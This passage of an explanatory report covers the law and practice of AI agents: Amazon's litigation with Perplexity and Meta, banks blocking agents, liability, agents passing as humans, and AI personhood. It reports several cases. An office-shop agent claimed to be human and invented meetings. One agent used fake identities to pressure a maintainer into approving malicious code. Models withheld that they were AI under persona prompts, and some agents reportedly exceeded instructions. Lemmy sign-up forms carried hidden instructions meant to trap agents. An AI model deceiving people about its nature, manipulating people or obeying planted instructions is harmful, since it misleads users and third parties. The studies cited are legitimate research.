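An injunction also requires evidence of harm. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this weak and abstract, and Amazon's warnings about security did not convince them either. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

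The judges limited their decision, writing "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The decision concerns two anti-hacking laws and rests on the evidence so far, because the case has not gone to trial. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, which covers wrongs such as negligence. It also has no force abroad, so a hotel in Lisbon would need advice on Portuguese law.

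### Does this cover an agent in the cloud?

Muse is a cloud agent, so its requests to Amazon come from a machine that Meta provides and calls "your own dedicated computer in the cloud". The court expressly declined to say whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers. Cooley advises that agents carry a greater legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay, and Ropes & Gray give similar advice.

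Amazon would have a good argument that Meta is the visitor. As in *Power Ventures*, a company's own systems contact the site, and the company keeps doing so after the site objects.

Meta could answer that providing a computer is different from using it. If the traveller rented a server and used it to look for hotels, nobody would say that the server's owner had visited the hotels' sites. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, mentions a copyright case that might help Meta. Cablevision, a television company, let customers record programmes on its remote machines, and a court held that the customers had made the copies because they had pressed the button. The comparison is imperfect because those customers chose the programme, whereas Muse selects which pages to open and what to click.

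Goldman compares this with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, a company that supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce seats quickly. RMG also seems to have routed its customers' requests through its own IP addresses to avoid blocks. An operator that does more than supply a tool may therefore count as the visitor in law, but nobody yet knows how much more it must do. Goldman expects courts to rule inconsistently and these cases to be expensive to defend.

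A test based on whose computer sends the request would have odd results. OpenAI's Dots can work from the cloud or from the user's own computer. If the traveller asked a Dot for the same room at the same price, the visit could be OpenAI's when the Dot worked from the cloud and the traveller's when it worked from their computer. The test would also encourage operators to run agents on users' computers, where websites find them hardest to detect. A test based on control, meaning how much the user decided, would make more sense. The traveller who names a hotel, a date and a price has decided nearly everything, while someone who tells an agent to "sort out my holiday" has decided very little.

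### Amazon tries again

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision made it harder for website owners to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" may enter their systems (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, and no judge asked for a vote (Search Engine Journal).

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about what Perplexity's servers did, as Constantin reports. If those servers did contact Amazon's directly, the fourth step of the court's reasoning in the August ruling would no longer hold.

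Perplexity asked Chesney's court to dismiss the new complaint. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that, at a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested a claim about conduct by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had dismissed parts of the lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads to proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims, but the ruling makes it risky to assume that every version of Comet has the same legal position.

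### Rules that bind the customer

The appeals court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. These terms are a contract between a site and the people who accept them, usually by opening an account. A hotel could therefore forbid its account holders from using agents and close the account of a traveller who sent one. The contract wouldn't bind Meta, which never accepted it.

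A contract claim can succeed after a CFAA claim has failed. The Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that copying LinkedIn's public pages was not access "without authorization". But hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, and a lower court found that it had broken the agreement by copying data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

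That case involved a company that gathered data for its own business. A hotel would find it much less attractive to enforce its terms against the traveller, because it would be punishing someone for trying to pay it. Goldman also worries that if many sites did this, people would have to check every site's terms before using ordinary software on it, and could face legal trouble if they forgot. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and Goldman sees a case for the law to support them. A clear notice when an agent arrives would be fairer than a clause the customer accepted years ago without reading.

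Sites can also block agents by technical means without proving anything in court. The August ruling stopped a judge's order against Perplexity, but it didn't give Perplexity a right to access the store.

### Amazon and Muse

Amazon combined the two methods when it blocked Muse on the night of 20 September, ten days after the court refused to reconsider. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Constantin reports that Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and that Meta had declined.

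Besides its complaints about identification and passwords, Amazon accused Muse of scraping data from customers' accounts. It also objected that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products that aren't based on their shopping history. Customers may not mind, but Amazon's advertising business, which made more than $68 billion in 2025, depends on people looking at its pages. Amazon can point out that its own agent, Buy for Me, identifies itself to other brands' sites and lets them opt out.

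Meta did not respond to reporters' questions about the block, but its launch material had already described how passwords are handled. According to Meta, a program on each user's cloud computer stores the real login details, and the AI model works with placeholders. Another component swaps in the real details as a request leaves the machine, so the model never sees a password.

Meta's account and Amazon's claim that Muse "appears to capture and store" customers' credentials could both be true, because a system can store a password without showing it to the model. The important question is whether the storage is safe. Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's design, and no published evidence from Amazon of any weakness in it.

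Amazon has not explained how it recognised Muse. A hotel could easily copy the wording of Amazon's notice, but it would still need a way to recognise agents to know when to display it.

### Why banks are stricter

Financial mistakes cost more than shopping mistakes. In October 2026, several large American financial companies announced limits on agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) describes four of them.

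| Company | Policy on outside agents | What customers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that log in as the customer | Share read-only data through approved services |
| Citigroup | Doesn't let agents log in or make transactions | Share limited read-only data in the same way |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Use its own assistant; read-only connections are in development |
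| Wells Fargo | Allows agents at the customer's risk, but may block them | Use an agent, unless the bank blocks it |

*‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called admitting any outside agent "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The banks fear that an agent might exceed its instructions, or that a fraudster might trick it into paying the wrong person. An agent that has the customer's password faces no limits beyond the customer's own.

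There is little evidence of harm so far. Some agents reportedly tried to go beyond their instructions, and some contacted banks' call centres. But Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says there are no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way. Morgan Stanley, which has also started blocking agents, said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms. Schwab's chief executive put the number of blocked attempts in the "tens and twenties" a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab may be missing others, since a password login can look the same whether a person or an agent makes it.

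Hong connects the banks' caution with incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including a campaign in which criminals' agents allegedly took more than 600,000 credit card records. Those incidents show that agents can do serious damage, but they are weaker evidence about a customer's own assistant, which doesn't need to break in because the customer has given it the password.

Banks also have a commercial reason to dislike agents. The National Law Review cites a warning from the economist Torsten Slok that agents could automatically move savings out of current accounts, which pay about 0.1% interest, into alternatives that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year, but that is a poor reason for customers to want agents blocked.

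Read-only access is a sensible compromise for now because it prevents agents from losing money through transactions, and it still allows for broader access later. The German company Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

American regulators may eventually decide whether banks must admit agents. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share account data with customers and with third parties they authorise. A court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the bureau is now rewriting it. The new version should settle who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. It could create a middle position between the two in the Amazon case by treating the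 agent as a third party but requiring the bank to admit it, through a separate channel with limited powers, if the customer asked.

### Whose visit do operators say it is?

Operators also have to answer this question when they decide whether to obey robots.txt. Google treats visits by Google-Agent, which browses on people's instructions, as the user's own, so it doesn't apply the file's rules to them. OpenAI leans toward the same view. Anthropic says it respects the file, so a site that uses it to block Anthropic's fetcher also blocks the user's request.

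Amazon takes the opposite view to Google's. Its file blocks GoogleAgent-Shopping and a Meta program that fetches individual links at a user's request. Modern Retail (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon also added ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT sends when it looks something up for a user. This was significant because OpenAI's researchers had found that the company's tools handled around 50 million shopping queries a day.

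The August ruling gives operators of fetchers less support than they might hope, because a fetcher usually sends its requests from the operator's own servers, which makes it more like Muse than Comet. But most of the pages that fetchers read are public, and *hiQ* already protects reading public pages from CFAA claims. An operator that ignores robots.txt to look up a room price is therefore probably not breaking that law. It is still disregarding the hotel's request, and the hotel may block it.

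Treating an agent's visit as the user's is also convenient for the companies that run agents, because it frees them from rules written for bots. Anthropic's policy suggests that a company can believe it is acting for a user and still choose to respect a site owner's wishes.

### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

Suppose the traveller asks for a room in May, the agent books one in March, and the hotel won't refund the €260. Under the August ruling the visit was the traveller's, but that doesn't settle whether the traveller must pay. The court decided only who had accessed a computer, and explicitly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts. Similarly, a car manufacturer may have to pay for a crash caused by faulty brakes, even though someone else was driving.

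The fairest rule would usually put the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it.

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The traveller typed "March" by mistake | The traveller |
| The agent misread "May" | The operator |
| The hotel's page showed the wrong dates | The hotel |
| A hidden instruction on another site misled the agent | Whoever hid it, and then the operator |
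| The agent cancelled a booking with a read-only token | The hotel, whose server should have refused |

The banks' contracts are much simpler and much harder on the customer. From 1 January 2027, a Chase customer who gives an agent access to an account will be authorising everything the agent does there, according to the National Law Review. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Under terms like these, the bank could leave the customer to bear the loss in every row of the table that involves the agent.

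JPMorgan thus treats an agent as a stranger when it tries to log in, but as the customer if it gets through and loses money. The bank could defend this by saying it warned customers not to share their passwords. That defense is reasonable if the customer ignored a clear warning, but less so if the bank could have stopped an obviously strange transfer and did nothing because its contract made the customer pay. Wells Fargo's new terms also disclaim any duty to monitor agents, although the bank is better placed than most customers to notice a problem.

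The law may not let banks shift all of this risk. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions but indicated that the rules on authorisation and liability may need clarifying. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, Bank of America is still working out who should be liable for payments an AI authorises. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, which would prevent some disputes over liability.

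Operators could accept some of the risk. Muse comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss, price drops and other problems, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. That would more than pay for the room in March, if the cover extends to a booking for the wrong month, but someone whose agent had sent $20,000 to the wrong account would recover $1,000 at most.

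Dividing the loss fairly requires knowing what happened, but the bank's records may not show this if the agent used the customer's password. The agent's operator may have a fuller record of the customer's instructions and the agent's actions, but it also has an interest in the outcome of the dispute. Customers who let an agent spend their money would benefit from keeping their own copy of their instructions.

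## How do agents come to pass as people?

Agents pass as people in four ways. An agent can work inside a user's session, so that its actions appear to be the user's. If it signs in to a bank with a customer's password, for example, the bank's records may show only that the customer signed in. An operator can give an agent a human name and life story. An agent can claim to be human without being told to. And people often assume that a fluent message came from a person. A measure that prevents one of these may not prevent the others.

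### Inside the user's session

An agent in the user's own browser looks like the user unless its maker adds a way to tell them apart. Perplexity declined to add one for Comet's use on Amazon. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Browser Use goes further, advertising that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

The Index covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Six of them sent a User-Agent header like Chrome's and used home or local IP addresses. Seven published a stable header and a list of IP addresses that sites could check. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests, although several other companies have since started signing theirs.

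For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. They conclude that most agents don't disclose this. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because they read documents and wrote to developers but did not test the agents. An agent may say it is an AI even if its documentation never mentions this. Only four companies responded with substantive comments when asked for corrections. The Index also predates the European disclosure duty of August 2026, so more agents may now disclose that they are AI.

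Companies that sell agents to other businesses generally leave disclosure to those businesses. If a hotel bought such an agent to answer guests' emails, the hotel would have to decide whether to tell guests that an agent was replying.

### A human name and a life story

An operator can give an agent a human identity in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The researchers instructed each model to play a human online partner, then asked it, 20 times each, five questions that an ordinary person might ask, such as "Are you a bot?" In one question, the user also said they were uncomfortable talking to an AI that posed as a human. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the partner was an AI.

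That test used a single deceptive prompt and three models that newer ones have since replaced. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 17 text models and six speech models with questions that people had written or spoken in five languages. Each model received a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, but no instruction about whether to disclose that it was an AI. When asked directly, the text models did so between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%.

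Disclosure rates can differ widely even between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI 13% of the time, and its GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so a receptionist who asked twice in different words might get different answers.

The researchers then took the three best text models and the three best speech models and varied their instructions.

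| What the model was told | How often it disclosed that it was an AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a role | 75–91% |
| To play a role | 52–78% |
| "Never say you are AI." | 3–27% |

Both evasive answers and claims to be human counted as failures to disclose, as in the earlier tests by Gausen and colleagues, so these are not rates of lying. An agent that changes the subject has not claimed to be human, but the receptionist still doesn't know that it is an AI.

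Giving a model a professional role can make it less likely to disclose that it is an AI, even if nobody intends to deceive. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 models that anyone can download by asking about their knowledge and expertise. Under neutral instructions, they acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When they played professionals, the rate fell to 36.2%. On the first question, it was 35.4% for a financial adviser and 3.8% for a neurosurgeon. The models omitted that they were AI rather than denying it, since the questions did not ask whether the professional was an AI. But someone who asks about a surgeon's training is presumably relying on that training being real.

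Adding one sentence that told the models to answer honestly if asked about their "true nature" raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. An operator who wants an honest agent with a human-sounding role can therefore fix much of the problem with this instruction, though a fraudster can just as easily remove it.

### When the agent makes the claim itself

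In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs called Sarah. It later claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons.

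The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, in a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting, also invented, in which security explained that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. Claudius passed this explanation on and then stopped claiming to be a person.

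Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. Parts of the set-up were misleading, since Claudius's instructions described the messaging system as email, but that hardly explains its claim about the blazer. One incident with a model that is now several generations old can't show how often agents make such claims. The customers all knew that Claudius was software, but a hotel guest who had only a phone number might have believed the claim and waited in the lobby for a person.

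Claudius gained nothing by its claim, but AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent created fake online identities and used them to pressure a software project's maintainer to approve malicious code. A ban on human personas would not have prevented either case, because neither operator appears to have asked its agent to pose as a person.

### When nobody asks

Agents often pass as people without anyone making a false statement. In the survey behind *RealityTest*, 62.6% of 503 UK adults had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, usually in customer service. That figure doesn't include people who never suspected they were dealing with an AI.

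The researchers also showed 784 people from 49 countries the last line of an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was a person or an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Another 18% were questions about the other party's life, such as whether they were married, and 11% were requests for something an AI might find difficult, such as a video call. In 37% of replies, people didn't try to find out, even though the instructions had told them to. Direct questions were especially rare in dating conversations, probably because they might offend a real match. In everyday life, people would presumably ask even less often, which adds to the case against disclosure only on request.

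An official body can assume that thousands of comments come from the people named on them. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. It received more than 20,000 comments against the plan, which its board rejected by seven votes to five. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that the comments had come through CiviClick, a company that sells an AI-powered campaigning platform. The regulator contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and most of those who replied had not submitted anything, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026).

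The regulator had some excuse, because the comments carried the names of real people. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. CiviClick advertises an automatic message generator, but Wilkins notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that nobody has established where the campaign used AI. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said that CiviClick made "the ultimate difference", but the interview was sponsored and he had an incentive to take credit for a narrow win.

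### An agent that must not claim to be human

Some operators tell their agents to be open about being AI. In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described autonomous AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One, signed "Tenner", wrote that its task was to turn $4.75 into $10 within 24 hours, and that its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It also said that it began everything it posted by stating that it was an AI.

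According to the email, this openness made no difference. CAPTCHAs stopped the agent on four servers of the social network Mastodon, and GitHub refused its data-centre address. In the email's words, "There is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled", because sites refused the agent just as they would refuse a scraper that did not identify itself.

The complaint is partly fair, but these sites had their own reasons. One forum deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old, a rule that would have applied to a new human user too. And an agent that joins forums to make money by the next day is much like the spammers moderators try to keep out. With a label, moderators would know that the newcomer is software, but that wouldn't give them a reason to let it in.

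The other email described traps for agents in the sign-up forms of Lemmy, a network of independent forums. Of 257 forums that required a written application, eight included an instruction for software in the form. The largest of these told bots to ignore everything else and give the answer to 24 + 24. A person would ignore this, while a naive agent would answer 48 and reveal that it is software. One forum hid its instruction in characters that don't appear on the screen. Such traps can identify agents that wouldn't identify themselves, but only if the agents obey whatever they read. They are also likely to catch some agents that weren't trying to hide.

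One of Schneier's readers suspected that the senders were people pretending to be agents. Schneier thought this possible, although both emails read like AI writing. A sender's claim to be an agent or a person doesn't prove which it is.

### People who pose as agents

On Moltbook, people posed as agents. The social network opened in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Its agents seemed to debate their own consciousness, start a religion centred on crustaceans and write manifestos against humanity. One widely shared post said that agents were performing for an audience whenever they coordinated. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it.

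The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI, and that anyone could post as an agent by sending a simple web request. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* also reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the activity on the site was the agents' own. Most agents ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and perhaps post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a person who keeps prompting it will make them less even. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li classed agents scoring under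 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring over 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% were labeled autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. None of the six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of one another, wrote 32% of all the comments.

The timing test is indirect, since a faulty server could also make an agent post irregularly. Li found no link between the timing and signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language. A 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, provided better support. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, as one would expect if their owners were at the keyboard. The exact percentages deserve less confidence than the general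 finding that people were heavily involved.

A person can also influence a post without writing it. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described to Fortune (2026) a middle category of posts that an AI wrote on a topic a person had chosen. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people influence even the posts that no one prompted directly, because owners write the files that determine an agent's opinions, manner and interests. The same study found that people had bypassed the site's checks on agents to run large spam campaigns.

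A label that the sender supplies can therefore pass off an agent as a person or a person as an agent. The romance-scam models posed as people, and some of Moltbook's most famous agents were people. It is harder to prove that an account has no person behind it than to prove that it has one. Signed requests could expose somebody at home who pretended to be Muse, but they can't show that a person didn't compose the message, because anyone can dictate a text to their agent.

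### When a site counts heads

A single false identity might get a discount from a receptionist. Many false identities can do more damage to online reviews, petitions, votes and public consultations, where a count of opinions is useful only if each one comes from a different person.

In October 2023 the UK government consulted the public on restricting tobacco and vapes. It received 118,756 responses and classified 90,835 as fraudulent. All but two of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid*. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported the restrictions.

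Suppose that all 27,921 valid respondents answered this question, and that everyone who did not support the restrictions opposed them. There were then about

27,921 × 0.796 = 22,225 supporters and 5,696 opponents.

If officials had counted the fraudulent responses too, support would have appeared to be

22,225 ÷ 118,756 = 19% instead of 80%.

A much smaller campaign would have been enough to reverse the majority. It would have needed just over

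22,225 − 5,696 = 16,529 false responses.

If each participant had run 88 agents, the average on Moltbook, 188 people could have outvoted the majority of nearly 28,000 genuine respondents. One person with a simple program could have done it alone. (The 88 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many people were behind the real campaign.)

The UK government noticed the automated responses to its 2023 tobacco and vape consultation because they arrived at high frequency from a small group of IP addresses and repeated the same wording. That pattern shows automation but not necessarily AI, since a basic script could have produced it. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) reports that researchers could not establish who organised the campaign. A current model could easily write 90,835 differently worded objections, and an operator could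 send them through home internet connections. The screening that worked in 2023 might then find very little, particularly at a local council with no specialist staff.

Stricter screening would also reject some real people. Identical wording does not prove fraud, since charities have long given their supporters letters to copy. A sudden rise in numbers does not prove it either. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) points out that agents may increase the volume of requests by helping people find services they are eligible for. A resident who asks an agent to write and send an objection has as much right to a hearing as one who writes it by hand. Excluding every response that an agent submitted would silence that resident, and a campaign could evade a labelling rule by leaving the label off.

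A count therefore needs evidence that a separate, eligible person is behind each entry, whether or not software typed it. A review site could accept one review for each paid stay, which would make a thousand false reviews of the hotel expensive. Elections use a register of voters. A petition could use personhood credentials, though these would not show that a signatory lived in the right town.

Officials can also judge the comments in a consultation on their merits instead of counting them as votes. An objection that identifies a real fault in a proposed rule is worth considering even if only one person, or one agent, sends it. Where numbers do influence the decision, officials could contact a random sample of the named senders before the vote, using addresses from an independent record. In California, that would probably have exposed the false comments while still letting residents use an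 agent.

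## Could an agent be granted the standing of a person?

A review site that accepts one review for each paid stay doesn't need to decide whether Muse is a person. The question is harder to avoid when an agent has a budget and a public profile, or when a state proposes to let an agent run a company.

"Human status" can mean three things. An agent might be a user in practice, with accounts, a wallet and a public voice. It might have legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in its own name. Or it might have moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake and people could wrong it, not just damage it. Having one of these doesn't guarantee either of the others.

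| | Can it act as a customer online? | Does it have legal personality? | Does it matter for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that owns the hotel | Yes, through its staff | Yes | No |
| A guest's dog | No | Not in most countries | Yes |
| A guest's newborn baby | No | Yes | Yes |
| Muse | Often | No | Doubtful |

A baby has legal rights, such as the right to inherit a house, even though it can't book a hotel room. A hotel company also has legal rights and can sue a guest, but closing it down would wrong only the people who depend on it. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces this distinction between a company's rights and a human being's to a commentary of 1250, in which Pope Innocent IV accepted that monasteries had rights but held that these differed in kind from a human being's because a monastery has no soul.

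Legal personality can also be partial. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* points out that companies own property, sign contracts and pay for the harm they cause, but can't vote. An account gives an agent much less than a company's legal standing. The literary scholar Ted Underwood, in *The marionette theater of AI*, compares the agents that post on the social network Bluesky to witches' familiars, because each agent depends on a human who pays for its computer and sets its rules.

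### Why give an agent legal personality?

The European Parliament raised the idea in February 2017, when it suggested in a resolution on robotics that a class of "electronic persons" could be held liable. The resolution was only a recommendation to the European Commission, and the EU has not created such a status.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a much fuller case in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents had routed the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the route.

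The law would first have to connect each agent's actions to a human, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They think it also needs "thick" identity, a way to pick out the agent itself as something with fairly stable goals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use agents so that they don't have to supervise every decision.
2. Agents will therefore sometimes cause harm that no careful user or developer could reasonably have prevented.
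3. Making those people pay won't prevent such harm.
4. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the threat of losing them could influence what it does.
5. The law can make that threat only if the agent has property to lose and the law can tell it apart from other agents.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, and the law would treat anything an agent did with that certificate as the company's act. The proposal doesn't require AI to be conscious, and they keep the moral argument for AI rights separate.

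The fourth step is the weakest. A company responds to fines because its managers fear lawsuits and angry shareholders. The traveller's agent has no such fears, and if it keeps no memory of earlier tasks, a fine next month may not affect how it books a room today. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) is sympathetic to personhood for AI but accepts that much more work is needed to learn whether legal incentives would influence AI at all.

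Arbel and colleagues propose a second mechanism that doesn't depend on fear. A-corps that keep losing lawsuits will run out of money, and better-behaved ones will replace them. But this works only after someone has been harmed, and it also favours A-corps that are good at not getting caught.

### Harm that nobody pays for

*Counterfeit People, Tools, and Kami* describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's chatbot had invented a discount policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own conduct. The tribunal found this argument remarkable and ordered the airline to pay. The argument failed because no law gave the chatbot a separate existence, but it might have succeeded if the airline had been able to register the chatbot as a company.

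Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank examines that danger in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them and put very little money in each. Suppose an operator backs 100 booking agents with €100,000, and one of them causes a hotel to lose €50,000. The hotel can recover the full loss if a single company runs all the agents, but only €1,000 if each agent has its own company with €1,000.

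Zucca also notes that many entities may run on the same model. Insurance works partly because houses rarely burn down on the same night, but a defect that makes a model misread "May" as "March" could affect all 100 agents at once. Capital rules might not cover such a failure. Insurers in the EU must hold enough money to survive a year with 99.5% probability, and a company under a similar rule could set nothing aside for a shared failure that has a one in a thousand chance of happening in a year.

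Zucca argues that AI entities could have limited liability if the law added together the liabilities of all entities under the same control, and if model developers paid for harm from defects and held the capital to do so. These conditions would protect the hotel, but they would also remove much of the reason to give the agent legal personality, since the money would come from the companies behind it.

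### Delaware's proposal

Delaware, where 68% of the Fortune 500 were incorporated in 2022, may soon test the idea of granting an agent the standing of a person. Its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, announced the plan in July with John Nay, whose company Norm AI encodes laws into AI systems, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the bill is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

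The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC, and its one owner would be either a human or an ordinary Delaware company. The AIC could do business and go to court in its own name, but it could not be a bank. Companies would first use the form in a 30-month trial under a state committee.

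The draft calls an AI agent a "person" only when the agent manages the company. The company, not the software, would be the party to a contract, and it would keep its bookings and debts if the owner replaced one agent with another. The draft would also presume that the agent knew anything it could derive from its training and intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. A court could therefore judge the company's conduct without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

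The owner would not normally have to pay the company's debts, but could have to if the company had too little capital or the owner used it for fraud. The owner could also be liable for using the company to break the law or letting it do business outside its stated purpose, even without knowing, if the owner should have known. The owner must also add money whenever the company's assets no longer exceed its liabilities, and creditors can enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty might require the owner to cover a large court judgment, although another clause makes the company alone responsible for its debts. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

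David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the plan "a solution in search of a problem". James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, fears it could protect AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that Delaware wants to define who is liable, not shield anyone from liability.

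Hoffman has a point, because an entrepreneur can already form an ordinary company and have an agent do most of its work. Delaware would add protection for the owner of a well-funded AIC against the argument that the company was merely the owner's instrument. That protection may attract investors, but a hotel with a large claim would be better off if it could sue the owner.

### Laws against AI personhood

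Other states have gone in the opposite direction. According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills against AI personhood or consciousness since 2022, and four of those states have enacted one. The table combines that count with local reports and The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which surveyed the bills in June.

| State | Latest known position |
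|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | In a House committee in March 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | A legislator has requested a bill for 2027 |

The early laws were hardly about AI. Idaho's also covers animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Washington's bill, which lists AI with atmospheric gases and the weather, came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. Newer bills deal with AI directly. Tennessee's, which passed the Senate 26–6 and the House 93–2, excludes AI from the legal definition of "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI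 systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personality.

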